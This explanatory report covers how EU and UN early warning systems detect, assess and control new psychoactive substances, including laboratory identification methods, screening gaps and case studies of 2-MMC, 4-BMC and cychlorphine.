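# Early warning systems for new psychoactive substances and the drug control decisions they feed

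## What are new psychoactive substances, and how does one become a controlled drug?

A new psychoactive substance (NPS) is a drug that may endanger public health and that the United Nations drug conventions do not list. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) says in *Understanding NPS chemistry and pharmacology* that the effects of these substances resemble those of cannabis, cocaine, heroin, LSD, MDMA (ecstasy) and methamphetamine. Sellers have marketed them as "legal highs", "research chemicals" and "bath salts". They are called "new" because they are recent arrivals on the market, although chemists first made several of them decades ago (UNODC, 2025).

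The Council of the European Union's *Council Framework Decision 2004/757/JHA* (2004), which sets minimum rules on drug trafficking offences, defines a new psychoactive substance in EU law as one that falls outside both UN conventions and "may pose health or social risks similar to" those of the drugs they cover. Anyone can check whether the conventions cover a substance, but deciding whether it may pose similar risks takes judgement. The word "may" sets a low bar, which is necessary because there is often almost no research on a substance's effects on people when a laboratory first finds it. UNODC's definition, in *What are NPS?*, is similar but requires only a possible "public health threat". UNODC also still counts substances that have come under international control since 2015, so that its figures stay comparable from year to year. A drug can therefore leave the EU's legal category and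 remain in UNODC's statistics.

The main families are these:

- Synthetic cannabinoids imitate THC, the main active ingredient of cannabis, and are often highly potent.
- Semi-synthetic cannabinoids, such as HHC, are chemically altered versions of compounds from the cannabis plant, common in vapes and sweets.
- Synthetic cathinones, such as mephedrone and 3-MMC, are stimulants that take the place of amphetamine, cocaine or MDMA.
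- Fentanyl derivatives are potent opioids, close relatives of the medical painkiller fentanyl.
- Nitazenes are a separate opioid family that, from 2019, largely displaced fentanyl derivatives in Europe.
- Orphines are a still newer opioid family, structurally similar to the potent opioid brorphine.
- New benzodiazepines are sedatives that often turn up in fake alprazolam and diazepam tablets.
- Phenethylamines are stimulants and hallucinogens, and include many of the early imitations of ecstasy.
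- Tryptamines are mostly hallucinogens, chemically related to the active substance in "magic" mushrooms.
- Arylcyclohexylamines, such as methoxetamine, are relatives of ketamine that make users feel detached from their bodies.
- Piperazines, such as BZP, are mostly stimulants.

The catalogue is still growing. UNODC now has separate groups for orphines and for analogues of etomidate, an anaesthetic.

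### Why a list leaves a gap

Two treaties underlie most of the world's drug laws. The 1961 Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs deals chiefly with cannabis, coca, opium and drugs that act like them. It limits them to medical and scientific purposes, according to UNODC's *The Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs of 1961*, and sorts them into four schedules with different degrees of control. The 1971 convention covers the stimulants, sedatives and psychedelics that the older treaty left out. Article 1 of the United Nations' *1971 Convention on Psychotropic Substances* (1971) defines a "psychotropic substance" as any substance in Schedule I, II, III or IV. Because this definition depends on listing and doesn't mention effects on the mind, it normally excludes even a close chemical relative of a listed drug.

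*Responding to new psychoactive substances*, a 2011 briefing from the EMCDDA (the EU's drug monitoring centre, since July 2024 the European Union Drugs Agency or EUDA), explains why legislators can only react to substances as they appear. The European Convention on Human Rights forbids convicting people of acts that were not crimes when they committed them, and the European Court of Human Rights has ruled that criminal law must be specific about what it forbids.

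That certainty also lets a seller see exactly which products to drop. *New psychoactive substances in Europe* (2016), by the EMCDDA and Eurojust, the EU agency for cooperation between prosecutors, describes entrepreneurs who treated the lists simply as exclusions from a potentially vast product range. Changing the law can take more than a year where parliament has to agree, and a replacement is often on sale by the time a ban takes effect. After Europe banned mephedrone, online shops began to advertise naphyrone in its place, although many of the packets held other drugs, some already illegal. The Swiss drug-checking service Saferparty describes 2-MMC as a common substitute for mephedrone and 3-MMC. Substitutes are not necessarily safer. The EMCDDA thought that control of the sedative GHB may have pushed some users towards GBL, which is at least as dangerous.

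A chemical difference between two substances can decide whether a case can be prosecuted. In 2013 Italian authorities intercepted parcels from a Dutch company and identified mephedrone, a controlled drug in both countries, among the contents. The Dutch authorities agreed to Italy's request for searches and opened their own investigation. Further analysis then indicated that the substance was a mephedrone derivative that Dutch drug law did not cover. Prosecutors might previously have used medicines law instead, as at least seven member states had done against new drugs. But in July 2014 the EU's Court of Justice had ruled that synthetic cannabinoids taken only for intoxication, with no benefit to health, are not medicinal products. According to EMCDDA and Eurojust, the conduct was now a crime in Italy but not in the Netherlands, so the Dutch could not carry out the request and closed their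 own case.

Some governments have tried to write laws that cover new drugs without naming each one. Ireland and the United Kingdom have long used tight "generic" definitions, which cover a family of chemical structures, while Bulgaria, Latvia and Malta have used looser "analogue" rules, according to the EUDA's *Perspectives on drugs*. Ireland went further in 2010 and prohibited the sale of harmful or addictive psychoactive substances for human consumption, without listing them. But Portugal's constitutional court struck down a similar law in Madeira for vagueness. The Netherlands rejected group definitions in 2012 because they might also cover substances with legitimate uses, but adopted one for cathinones in July 2025.

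The evidence on whether group bans work is mixed. The EUDA's *European Drug Report 2026* (2026) partly attributes a fall in the number of new substances appearing each year to controls in Europe and in source countries. When China banned synthetic cannabinoids as a group in 2021, supply to Europe shrank, but there are now signs that manufacture has moved to Europe. China banned nitazenes as a group in July 2025, and the EUDA already sees orphines as a possible replacement. Five member states reported 18 deaths with confirmed exposure to orphines between June 2024 and January 2026, but the Chinese ban cannot explain all of these because the period began a year before it. The review *Legal approaches to new psychoactive substances* (2023) concluded that the serious disadvantages of generic laws outweigh their advantages. From the market evidence alone, it seems safe to conclude only that a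 group ban makes it harder to sell new molecules from the banned family but does not stop sellers from looking for another family.

### Three levels of control

A substance can be controlled nationally, across the EU or worldwide. A country can act before the EU or UN does, and EU law lets member states take whatever national measures they think appropriate. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can add a substance to an annex of the 2004 Framework Decision. Member states must then punish its production and trafficking, though this rule does not cover acts committed exclusively for personal consumption. The Commission on Narcotic Drugs (CND), a UN body of states, votes on adding substances to the schedules of the two UN drug conventions, and countries that are party to the relevant convention must then apply the controls at home. EU law defines a "drug" to include any substance covered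 by either convention, so a substance newly listed by the UN becomes a "drug" under EU law without a separate EU decision.

National, EU and UN controls don't follow a fixed order. HHC came under international control in December 2025 without first appearing in the EU annex. More often, national bans come first and the EU follows. When the Commission listed the cathinones 2-MMC, NEP and 4-BMC in *Commission Delegated Directive (EU) 2025/2062* (2025), 21 of the 27 member states already had some control on 2-MMC, 21 on NEP and 20 on 4-BMC. The UN system had not yet assessed any of the three. For most countries, the EU listing added a common offence, so that police and courts could work together across borders without the problem that made the Italian case fail.

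### The six steps from detection to control

The same worry about mismatched laws led to the creation of the EU system. MDMA and similar "designer drugs" had surprised European governments in the late 1980s and early 1990s. On a Dutch initiative, they agreed to the Council of the European Union's *1997 Joint Action on New Synthetic Drugs*, which set up an exchange of information on new drugs, a joint assessment of their risks and a procedure for banning them by unanimous vote.

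EU law still groups the work under early warning, risk assessment and control. The full process, from laboratory analysis to legislation, has six steps, and the worldwide system has a counterpart for each.

| Step | In the EU | Worldwide | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Laboratories analyse seizures, samples from users and samples from poisoning cases | National laboratories do the same | The laboratories miss the drug |
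| Notification | A national focal point reports the drug to the EUDA, which alerts all member states | Governments report to UNODC's Early Warning Advisory | The warning comes too late |
| Monitoring | The EUDA watches for signs of harm and spread | UNODC looks for the most harmful, persistent and common substances | Analysts overlook a signal, or chase a false one |
| Assessment | The EUDA writes an initial report; if the Commission asks, its Scientific Committee then judges the risks | The World Health Organization's Expert Committee on Drug Dependence judges them | Thin evidence misleads the experts |
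| Decision | The Commission adopts a delegated directive, to which Parliament and Council can object | The CND votes | A ban goes through without good grounds, or a needed one fails |
| Entry into force | Member states change their laws within six months | Treaty parties change theirs | The ban comes too late |

Detection is harder than the table suggests. A laboratory normally confirms a drug by comparing it with a reference standard, a pure and certified sample, but often no standard is on sale for a drug that is new to the market. The measurements from the first laboratory to identify the drug must then partly substitute for one, as the EMCDDA explained in *The EU Early Warning System on new psychoactive substances (NPS)*. Notification matters because laboratories elsewhere can use those measurements to add the drug to their routine screening. Small local outbreaks are the easiest to miss.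 The EUDA gives the example of alpha-PHiP, a cathinone sometimes sold as "flakka", which can do serious harm in one area before health agencies notice it.

4-BMC is a recent example of how long the later steps take. It had been on the EU market since at least 2011, faded after 2017 and came back in 2024, when authorities seized about a tonne. On 4 February 2025 the EUDA placed it under intensive monitoring, asking the whole network to speed up its reports. The Scientific Committee met on 20 and 21 May, and the Commission adopted its directive on 14 October. Parliament and Council then had two months to object. The directive appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 23 December and entered into force on 12 January 2026. The EUDA's *EU takes action to control three harmful new drugs* gives 12 July as the deadline for national laws, a little over seventeen months after intensive monitoring began.

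Under the Framework Decision, the Commission must consider whether a drug's harm to health is life-threatening. Countries had reported 63 deaths with confirmed exposure to NEP and eight with confirmed exposure to 2-MMC. Confirmed exposure means that the drug was present, which does not prove that it caused the death. For 4-BMC, countries had reported three suspected poisonings, but no confirmed ones and no deaths. The Commission based its case for controlling 4-BMC on the large new seizures and on the drug's resemblance to mephedrone and other cathinones already under UN control. It acknowledged that many questions about the risks needed further research.

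It is the weakest of the three cases, though not an unreasonable one. Twenty national controls were already in place, so the listing changed little for most countries. If the Commission had waited for confirmed deaths, it would have had better grounds for a ban, but the ban would have come later. Anyone who runs such a system has to choose between the risk of acting on weak evidence and the risk of acting too late, usually before knowing which would do more harm for a given drug.

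## How does the EU Early Warning System detect and report a new substance?

The evidence for such decisions starts when a chemist analyses a sample, most often one seized by police or customs officers. On 14 March 2014, customs officers in Stockholm seized about 100 grams of powder that turned out to contain 2-MMC, a cathinone that the EU brought under control almost twelve years later. The EMCDDA notified the other member states on Sweden's behalf on 8 May, 55 days after the seizure (EUDA, 2025).

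### From a seized powder to a formal notification

The EU Early Warning System connects 29 national early warning systems: those of the 27 member states, Türkiye and Norway. Each country has a national focal point, a body that gathers drug data at home and reports it to the agency in Lisbon. Together the focal points form the Reitox network. The EMCDDA described how the parts fit together in its operating guidelines of December 2019, which the EUDA still cited in 2025 for its work on 2-MMC. A typical case runs like this:

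1. Police or customs officers seize a powder, and a forensic laboratory analyses it. Other samples come from poisoned patients, post-mortem examinations, drug-checking services and test purchases online.
2. The laboratory reports an unfamiliar drug within its national early warning system, which may also include poison centres, hospitals, medicines regulators and universities.
3. The national focal point sends the EUDA a case report with the chemical data and the circumstances of the find.
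4. The EUDA checks whether the drug meets the legal definition of a new psychoactive substance.
5. If it does, the EUDA sends a formal notification to the whole network and starts to monitor the drug.
6. The other focal points pass the notification on to their own laboratories and partners.

Some cases end at the fourth step. In *Nota de orientación 2*, the Spanish edition of an EMCDDA guidance note, Evans-Brown (2020) explains that the agency first asks the focal point for any missing information, and the focal point asks the laboratory. If nobody can supply it, the agency discards the report. It also discards reports on substances outside the definition, and tells the focal point why. Discarding incomplete reports protects the network from false finds, but the agency could presumably also discard a real discovery by a poorly equipped laboratory.

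A formal notification gives the drug's names and identifiers, its chemical and physical properties, the methods the laboratory used to identify it, and the circumstances of the find. It also includes what the agency knows about the drug's effects and toxicity. The agency searches patents and scientific papers for this information, and may draw analogies with better-studied drugs, provided it states the uncertainties.

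The standard of proof is much higher for a drug's identity than for its dangers. The EMCDDA reserves formal notifications for "analytically confirmed" identifications, so a seller's label or a user's account is not enough. The country must also submit its measurements, although the 2019 guidelines don't require a particular technique. If a report later proves wrong, the country can retract it once the EMCDDA and the focal point have checked and agreed.

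The official date of a first identification is the day officers seized the powder or someone took the sample, not the day of the analysis or the notification. For the Stockholm powder, that is 14 March. This rule keeps laboratory delays visible in the statistics, but the recorded date doesn't show when a drug arrived. Seizure data now indicate that 2-MMC was on the EU market in 2013.

Case reports go into the European Database on New Drugs, which the agency runs. The reports contain no personal data. The database holds what the countries report and what the agency finds itself. It is open at all times to members of the network and selected members of the national systems, who apply for access through their focal point.

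### Single cases and yearly totals

After a formal notification, information on a drug reaches the EUDA in two forms. Event-based reports describe single cases, such as a seizure, a sample from a user or a poisoning. Aggregated reports give a country's totals for a calendar year, and the focal points submit them the following January. These reports should cover every confirmed identification of a new substance by members of the national system that year.

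A focal point should report quickly when its country first identifies a drug that has already been notified. It can send later finds as case reports or leave them for the yearly report, depending on how serious they are. The EMCDDA may therefore not learn of a routine January seizure until a year later. The agency especially asks for quick reports of outbreaks, cross-border threats, and events involving a drug under intensive monitoring or a "substance of high concern".

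Substances of high concern are poisons and medicines that are neither new psychoactive substances nor controlled drugs, but that turn up in drugs or in their place. The 2020 list in *Nota orientativa 7* (Evans-Brown, 2020) includes strychnine, lead, several rat poisons and the vitamin E acetate found in some vaping liquids. One of the incidents behind the list occurred in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where fake diazepam tablets containing haloperidol, an antipsychotic, led to 930 cases of involuntary muscle contractions in 2014 and 2015. Such tablets would fall outside a system limited to new psychoactive substances. Focal points that are unsure whether to report a find should report it.

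For 2-MMC, the EUDA used the yearly totals for 2013 to 2024 to trace the market and the case reports to describe serious poisonings in detail. For the first weeks of 2025, which no yearly report yet covered, it sent the focal points a special questionnaire and warned that the answers were not comparable with the yearly seizure data. The EUDA may also have counted some material twice in the yearly totals, because one authority may have recorded a consignment as a legal import before another seized it. The EUDA can't tell how much material this affects.

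### How the agency looks for trouble

In 2024 the system made its thousandth formal notification, for delta-9-THC-methylcarbonate. Member states identified 47 new substances that year, according to the EUDA's *The EU Early Warning System monitors 1000 NPS*. That is close to the 49 in 2011, which the EMCDDA described at the time as the most ever reported in a year. In 2025 the EUDA was monitoring 178 synthetic cathinones alone. It cannot study each drug closely, so it looks for signals, which are signs that a drug may be causing harm or spreading.

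Part of this work is toxicovigilance, the continuous collection and assessment of reports on serious poisonings and deaths. The EMCDDA put particular effort into standardising how countries record these cases, because a cluster spanning several countries is hard to recognise if each country describes its patients differently.

The agency also searches public sources, which can alert it to an outbreak before the official report arrives. As of 2019 its tools included Google Alerts, Twitter and MedISys, a medical news monitor developed by the Commission's Joint Research Centre. They covered thousands of sources in many languages, and mass poisonings were among the main events they detected. The agency treats these findings as unofficial, even when a government department published them, and tries to confirm them with the focal point of the country concerned.

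Staff weigh the signals at a signal review meeting and choose a response. The main options within the network are these:

| Response | Trigger | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Routine monitoring | A formal notification | Countries report their first find quickly and later ones as case reports or in yearly totals |
| Intensive monitoring | Signs that a drug could pose serious health or social risks | Countries speed up reports of every event with the drug; the EUDA may ask for more data |
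| Briefing | An event or situation on which members need background | Members need take no immediate action |
| Advisory | An important event or situation that is relevant to Europe | Members assess it, but not necessarily at once |
| Alert | Urgent information about a possibly serious risk within Europe | Members must give it immediate attention |

The formal notification is the same type of message as the last three, and it too might not need immediate attention. In any of these messages, the agency can suggest responses, such as stocking more naloxone, the antidote to opioids, and it always asks members for any further information they have. Members decide how to use the contents but need the agency's permission to publish the message.

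Unlike these messages, intensive monitoring changes the reporting rules for as long as it lasts. *Nota orientativa 6* (Evans-Brown, 2020) gives five grounds for it: reports of health problems, reports of social problems, seizures, the drug's known or likely effects, and its potential to spread. The EUDA uses the same five criteria when it decides whether to write an initial report. For that decision, the 2019 guidelines set a low threshold for potential to spread, which is met once more than one member state has identified the drug. The other four criteria have no numerical threshold, so much depends on the agency's judgement. The agency emails the network its reasons for placing a drug under intensive monitoring and regularly reviews the list of these drugs. It removes a drug if it concludes that the drug doesn't seem to pose serious risks, or once the EU or the UN controls it, and can put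 it back if new data give cause for concern.

The EUDA placed 2-MMC under intensive monitoring on 10 July 2024, citing signs of greater availability and harm in parts of Europe. Before its return, the drug had almost vanished from 2018 to 2021, when countries reported nine cases of 2-MMC powder totalling 39 grams. From 2022 to the end of 2024 they reported 1,902 cases totalling 45.7 tonnes. Nearly all of that weight was Dutch imports from India, about 11 tonnes of which dated from before 2024.

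Intensive monitoring therefore came late as a warning about supply. This may be partly because reporting was yearly, and focal points did not have to submit their 2023 totals until January 2024. The agency may also have been waiting for stronger signs of serious harm, which large quantities alone don't prove. Intensive monitoring did speed up reporting in time for the initial report, for which the EUDA began collecting additional information in February 2025.

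### What states must report, and to whom

Article 8 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1322* (2023) now sets out the legal duty to report. Each member state must make sure that its focal point and its Europol national unit, which is its liaison office with the EU police agency, provide the available information on new substances "in a timely manner and without undue delay". The duty covers detection, use, manufacture, distribution and trafficking, any commercial, medical or scientific uses, and any known or possible risks. The EMCDDA also asks countries to report national bans.

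The article sets no deadline in days for routine reports and covers only information that is "available", so a country that tests few samples can obey the law and still report little. But once the EUDA is preparing an initial report, a focal point has two weeks to answer a request for more information. For 2-MMC, the agency sent its questions on 28 February 2025 and had largely finished collecting the information by 14 March, with replies from all 27 member states, Türkiye and Norway.

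Police forces can also report a new drug through their Europol national unit instead of the focal point. The EUDA must cooperate with Europol when it collects and assesses information. Europol also receives the agency's notifications and alerts, and should pass them on through its police network. For an initial report, Europol supplies what it knows about the criminal groups that make or traffic the drug, including any signs of violence or money laundering. The focal points can rarely know much about this because most of their information comes from laboratories and health services.

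### How national systems differ

The EU has never prescribed how countries should organise their national early warning systems. The EMCDDA wrote its guidelines to standardise what countries report, and left the organisation to them because they differ in size, geography, health care and drug problems. Spain's government body for drug policy, the Plan Nacional sobre Drogas (2024), lists a wide range of regular contributors, including treatment centres, hospital emergency departments, forensic institutes, prison treatment units, toxicology laboratories and secondary schools.

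The 2-MMC file shows how much such differences affect the European data. Samples from drug-checking services can reveal what people are actually taking. Seven member states (Austria, Czechia, France, the Netherlands, Portugal, Slovenia and Spain) reported 1,902 such samples containing 2-MMC, all but two dating from 2022 or later. The other twenty member states reported none.

Some laboratories also don't distinguish 2-MMC from two other substances whose molecules differ from it only in the position of one group of atoms. The EUDA left out every find for which a country had not specified which of the three it was, so the totals may be too low. It also acknowledged that some finds reported as 2-MMC may have been one of the other two.

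By March 2025 Bulgaria, Cyprus, Denmark and Slovakia had never reported 2-MMC. The European data alone can't show whether the drug had not reached them, their laboratories had missed it, or nobody had passed the result on. A high reported weight doesn't necessarily mean many users, either. The Netherlands accounted for 97% of the reported weight of 2-MMC powder because of 148 imports, and the EUDA describes the country as an apparent entry point for cathinones bound for European suppliers. A map of the seized and imported weight would therefore mostly show where the drug entered the EU.

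### What changed in July 2024

The 2023 regulation, which began to apply on 2 July 2024, left the core of the system unchanged. Legislators wrote in the preamble that the rules on early warning, initial reports and risk assessment had only recently been amended and should stay the same. The 2019 guidelines therefore still describe the method well, although their article references are out of date.

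The regulation did add new duties. The EUDA must run a European drug alert system that covers risks from any drug, old or new, and focal points must report serious risks to it "immediately", a stricter word than Article 8 uses. If needed, the agency can also develop warnings for people who use drugs. It can also carry out threat assessments, quick studies of new developments that describe what might happen if nobody acts and what governments could do.

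The most useful addition for detecting new substances may be a network of forensic and toxicology laboratories. Each member state can appoint up to three. The laboratories share data, train specialists and work towards common methods, and the EUDA can pay for projects such as developing reference standards. The agency gets access to their results without paying for its own laboratory. The network could reduce the differences that made the 2-MMC figures unclear, but the regulation only allows states to appoint laboratories and doesn't require those laboratories to test more samples.

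The regulation also requires focal points to be scientifically independent and to have adequate staff and funding, part of which comes from the EUDA. The agency had until 3 July 2026 to assess each focal point for the first time, and can recommend improvements with a timetable. If a focal point still fails to carry out its tasks by the date set, the agency's Management Board must vote on whether to suspend its EU funding. Suspension takes a two-thirds majority, and the country concerned has no vote. The penalty is awkward because a focal point that reports badly for lack of staff would have even less money for staff. The threat makes more sense as pressure on the national government, which provides the rest of the budget.

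## Why can a new drug circulate for months before a laboratory identifies it?

Even a well-staffed focal point can report only what its country's laboratories recognise. Most laboratory tests compare a sample with known drugs, so they work worst on a drug that has just appeared. Reanalysing old data gives an idea of how much they miss. In *A New Strategy for Efficient Retrospective Data Analyses for Designer Benzodiazepines*, Pan, Rasmussen and colleagues (2022) searched 13,514 stored data files on blood from drivers suspected of drug use in eastern Denmark. They found 90 likely cases of designer or uncommon benzodiazepines. The laboratory had confirmed 47 of these at the time but had not reported the other 43.

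### How a chemist identifies an unknown drug

The quickest test is an immunoassay, which uses antibodies that bind to molecules of a particular shape. It is cheap and takes minutes, but a drug with a different shape gives a negative result. Fentanyl test strips work this way and don't react to nitazenes, according to *Nitazenes*, a review from September 2025. Strips made for nitazenes now exist, but they can't distinguish between nitazenes and they miss some, so a negative result can falsely reassure a user. Officers also use portable instruments on seized powders. These may detect characteristic chemical groups, but *Soft Independent Modeling of Class Analogies*, a 2025 study of screening methods, rates their specificity as low.

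Laboratories rely heavily on gas chromatography with mass spectrometry (GC-MS) to identify seized drugs. The chemist vaporises the sample and sends it through a column, from which different substances emerge at different times. The instrument then breaks each substance's molecules into charged fragments with a beam of electrons and records the fragments' masses as a spectrum. The electrons have a standard energy, so a drug breaks up in much the same way on any make of instrument. *PS2MS*, a 2024 paper on predicting spectra, describes the usual routine. A match in a spectral library gives a preliminary identification, which the chemist confirms by comparing the spectrum and the time in the column with those of a reference standard. If the drug is missing from the library, the first step fails.

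Some drugs also have exactly the same mass. Isotonitazene and protonitazene, for example, consist of the same atoms and differ only in whether a short carbon chain is branched or straight. Their fragments can look much alike. A column can often separate them, but the chemist needs standards of both to know which is which. The distinction matters to users. Estimates collected in *Detection of Nitazenes (2-Benzylbenzimidazoles)* (Scully, Castle and colleagues, 2026) put isotonitazene at about nine times fentanyl's potency and protonitazene at about three and a half times.

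High-resolution mass spectrometry measures mass to within a few thousandths of an atomic mass unit. Nitrogen gas and carbon monoxide both have a mass of 28 when rounded, but their exact masses are 28.006 and 27.995. This precision lets a chemist narrow an unknown drug down to one or a few chemical formulas, even if no library contains it. A formula shows how many of each atom are present but not how they are joined, so even a perfect mass measurement could not distinguish isotonitazene from protonitazene, which have the same formula.

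Nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) can show how a molecule is put together without a reference standard. The chemist puts the sample in a strong magnetic field and reads signals from the atomic nuclei. Each signal depends on the neighbouring atoms, so together they reveal the molecule's structure. But NMR needs a fairly pure sample, and far more of the drug than a tube of blood contains. Swedish chemists had 0.96 grams of powder when they identified cychlorphine, an orphine, by GC-MS and NMR, according to the EUDA's initial report on the drug, *Cychlorphine*. A toxicologist who has only a dead person's blood may have to wait until somebody seizes the powder.

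### Where the time goes

Much of the delay comes from targeted tests, which detect only the drugs on a list. The Victorian Institute of Forensic Medicine in Melbourne has a general blood test for 327 common medicines and illicit drugs, and a second test for more than 550 new psychoactive substances. From 2021 to 2025 it used the second test in 1,892 (9%) of the 21,486 deaths for which it did basic blood testing. It chose them by the circumstances of the death, the person's history of drug use and earlier results. It found nitazenes in 23 deaths, and Scully and colleagues, who work at the institute, acknowledge that it may have missed others.

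The list itself often lagged behind the market. The institute added protonitazene in December 2021, almost a year before first finding it, but did not add methylenedioxynitazene until 16 September 2025. A reanalysis for research then found methylenedioxynitazene in blood from a death in the second quarter of 2024, more than fourteen months before the institute listed it. The same blood contained two other nitazenes already on the list, so the institute had probably still linked the death to nitazenes.

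Late additions to a screening list can also distort the apparent spread of a drug. N-desethyl isotonitazene was first found in Victoria about two years after it emerged in Europe and the United States. But the institute had added it to the list only in January 2024, a few months before that first find, so part of the gap may be due to late testing. The institute also ran a broader high-resolution search that might have detected the drug sooner, so the drug could equally have reached Victoria late.

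Reference standards arrive late because a manufacturer can't make one until somebody has worked out the drug's structure. Laboratories then have to pay for it. Skinnider (2024) writes in *Hiding in plain sight* that they cannot realistically acquire a standard for every possible drug and have to choose. UNODC (2026) had counted 1,525 substances by August 2026, 110 of them first reported in the 2025/6 period. It puts the average life of a new substance on a national market at less than two years. A laboratory that waits a year for a standard may well receive it when the drug is already disappearing from the market.

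Potent drugs are hard to find in blood, even when a laboratory is looking for them, because their concentrations can be very low. Nitazene levels in the Victorian deaths ranged from 0.1 to 33 nanograms (billionths of a gram) per millilitre. In one of those deaths, the blood contained 1.3 nanograms of protonitazene per millilitre and about 300 times as much methamphetamine. *Post‐Mortem Identification and Toxicological Findings of Fluetonitazepyne and Isotonitazepyne*, a 2025 study of two newer nitazenes, also reports a median of 1.3 nanograms per millilitre.

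Older GC-MS methods often miss nitazenes at low concentrations, according to *Nitazenes*. For cychlorphine, the EUDA expects blood levels of around a nanogram per millilitre or less, and it found no published method for measuring the drug in biological samples. Some nitazenes also break down after death. Scully and colleagues cite a rat study that suggested counts of nitazene deaths could be up to a third too low, although results from rat blood may not apply to humans.

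A new drug can also be missed because the sample contains other drugs. A laboratory that has already found cocaine or heroin has a plausible explanation for a death and little reason to pay for a further search. All but one of the 23 people in Victoria had taken something else, most often a stimulant.

Figures for laboratory turnaround are scarce. The formal notification of cychlorphine came more than six months after the Swedish seizure, compared with 55 days for 2-MMC, but both intervals include reporting and checking as well as laboratory work. Much of the delay from backlogs and cost probably arises because they affect which samples laboratories choose to test. A laboratory with a queue of court cases is unlikely to start with a single gram of unidentified powder. The University of Alberta's *AI-powered platform could help law enforcement get ahead of designer drugs* (2024) describes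 identifying new drugs as labour-intensive and dependent on expensive reference data.

### How many samples go by before the first detection

The effects of these problems multiply. Suppose that laboratories test a share *t* of the samples containing a new drug, and that a share *r* of those tests can recognise it. Each sample then has a *t* × *r* chance of revealing the drug, so the first detection takes, on average, 1/(*t* × *r*) samples. With invented values of 0.2 for *t* and 0.1 for *r*, the chance is 0.02 and the average is 50 samples.

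The number of samples it takes to detect the drug varies widely by chance. With the same values, there is a 36% chance that the drug is still undetected after 50 samples, and a 5% chance after about 150. Raising *r* from 0.1 to 0.5 would cut the expected number of samples to 10 without any extra testing, which is the argument for spending money on standards and libraries.

The formula wrongly assumes that each sample offers an independent chance of identifying the drug. A laboratory that lacks a drug on its list will miss it in every sample. If a drug spreads in a region served only by such a laboratory, *r* is zero there and the drug will remain unidentified until the list changes. However, chemists pick out suspicious samples, so *t* may be higher for new drugs than for samples in general. The 9% in Victoria therefore probably understates *t* for nitazene deaths.

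### Shared libraries and second looks at old data

Sharing spectra is the cheapest way to raise *r*. The Melbourne institute identified etodesnitazene in late 2021 using HighResNPS, an online database of high-resolution data on new drugs. The EUDA and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre run a GC-MS library and update it every quarter, according to the EUDA's *Consolidated Annual Activity Report 2025* (2026). The EU system received reports of 50 new substances in 2025, so about a dozen would typically appear between updates.

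High-resolution instruments can also record signals that nobody was looking for. When a laboratory learns of a new drug, it can search the stored files without retesting the samples. This used to take too much work to be routine. Pan and colleagues automated the search with filters for mass, time in the column and signal strength, and can now check all their files from drivers for a new benzodiazepine in under a minute. Only nine of the 99 hits they examined were false alarms, and all nine involved the same two drugs.

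The 43 unreported findings remain tentative because the laboratory had not confirmed them with its second method. Seven of them appeared only when the researchers lowered the threshold for signal strength to a quarter of the routine level. A laboratory could use the lower threshold every day, but it would have to check more false signals.

In a similar search of data from more than 12,000 clinical urine samples, Skinnider and colleagues found that fluorofentanyl, a synthetic opioid, had been spreading unnoticed in the community. They bought standards to confirm some of their findings and used them to develop new clinical tests. Such a search comes too late to help the patient who gave the sample, but it can still alert doctors while the drug is circulating.

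Identifying a new drug also requires some idea of what to look for. *Developments in high-resolution mass spectrometric analyses of new psychoactive substances*, a 2022 review, describes an experiment in which software extracted 8,343 compounds from 13 plasma samples. A statistical model then picked out 55 of the 57 drugs the researchers had added, but it still relied on drug databases to name them.

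### The EUDA's laboratory network

The EUDA's new laboratory network had 63 members by October 2025. According to the EUDA, they include forensic laboratories that analyse seizures, customs laboratories at borders, and toxicology laboratories that work for courts or hospitals. This mix could help toxicologists, since a forensic chemist who has identified a powder by NMR can tell them what to look for in blood samples.

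At the network's first in-person meeting, in October 2025, the EUDA launched a kit of reference standards for 14 new synthetic opioids, including nitazenes and orphines, so that each laboratory doesn't have to choose and buy its own. Most of the network's national laboratories received a cychlorphine standard this way. But the EUDA warned in its 2026 initial report that some laboratories did not routinely screen for cychlorphine, so it might be under-detected on the market and in poisonings.

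The kit's effect on detection is hard to measure. By March 2026, countries had reported 31 deaths with confirmed exposure to cychlorphine, 30 of which occurred in August 2025 or later. Better testing may account for some of that increase, but seizures also rose steeply in 2025. The kit has only fourteen standards, while 50 substances were new to the EU system that year.

### Predicting drugs that no library contains

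Machine learning can help laboratories prepare for new drugs before reference standards exist. In 2021 Skinnider and colleagues published DarkNPS, a model trained on the structures of known designer drugs to generate plausible new ones. Given mass spectrometry data on an unidentified drug, it ranks the generated structures that fit. The top-ranked structure was correct 51% of the time, and the correct structure was in the top ten 86% of the time. The University of British Columbia lists the US Drug Enforcement Administration, UNODC, the EU drugs agency and Germany's federal criminal police among the model's users.

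Later systems addressed the problem of missing spectra. *Deep Learning-Enabled MS/MS Spectrum Prediction Facilitates Automated Identification Of Novel Psychoactive Substances* (2023) introduced NPS-MS, which predicts the spectrum that a given structure would produce. A laboratory can compare its measurements with these predictions when no real spectrum exists. The University of Alberta says the system's developers trained it using results from DarkNPS. The researchers used it to identify a new relative of the anaesthetic PCP in a powder seized in Denmark, without a reference standard. *PS2MS* applies deep learning to the same problem for GC-MS.

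A shortage of data limits such models. *Critical review on in silico methods for structural annotation of chemicals*, from 2024, says that training a model to generate structures usually takes more than 500,000 different chemicals, far more than the public collections of measured spectra contain. Developers partly make up for this by training on computed spectra, but errors in those spectra may carry over into the results. Drugs that differ only in the position of a few atoms are also likely to remain hard to tell apart, because their measured spectra are so similar. For now, a laboratory can use a ranked list of candidates to decide which standard to buy or have made, and then confirm the drug against that standard.

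## What do other data sources reveal that seizures miss?

Better tests help only with the samples that reach a laboratory, and police and customs officers supply many of those. The number of seizures therefore depends on where officers search as well as on what is for sale. In 2024, while police and customs activity was increasing, EU member states reported more cocaine seizures than the year before but a smaller total weight. According to the EUDA, wastewater measurements showed that cocaine use was still rising in many European cities, although the weight seized might by itself have suggested a shrinking market.

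For a new drug, seizures can be even more misleading. The EUDA collected these figures on cychlorphine for June 2024 to March 2026:

| Country | Seizures | Poisonings with confirmed exposure | Deaths with confirmed exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 108 | 10 | 24 |
| Latvia | 107 | 0 | 0 |
| Sweden | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| Finland | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Netherlands | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Italy | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Austria, Germany, Norway and Spain | 4 | 0 | 0 |

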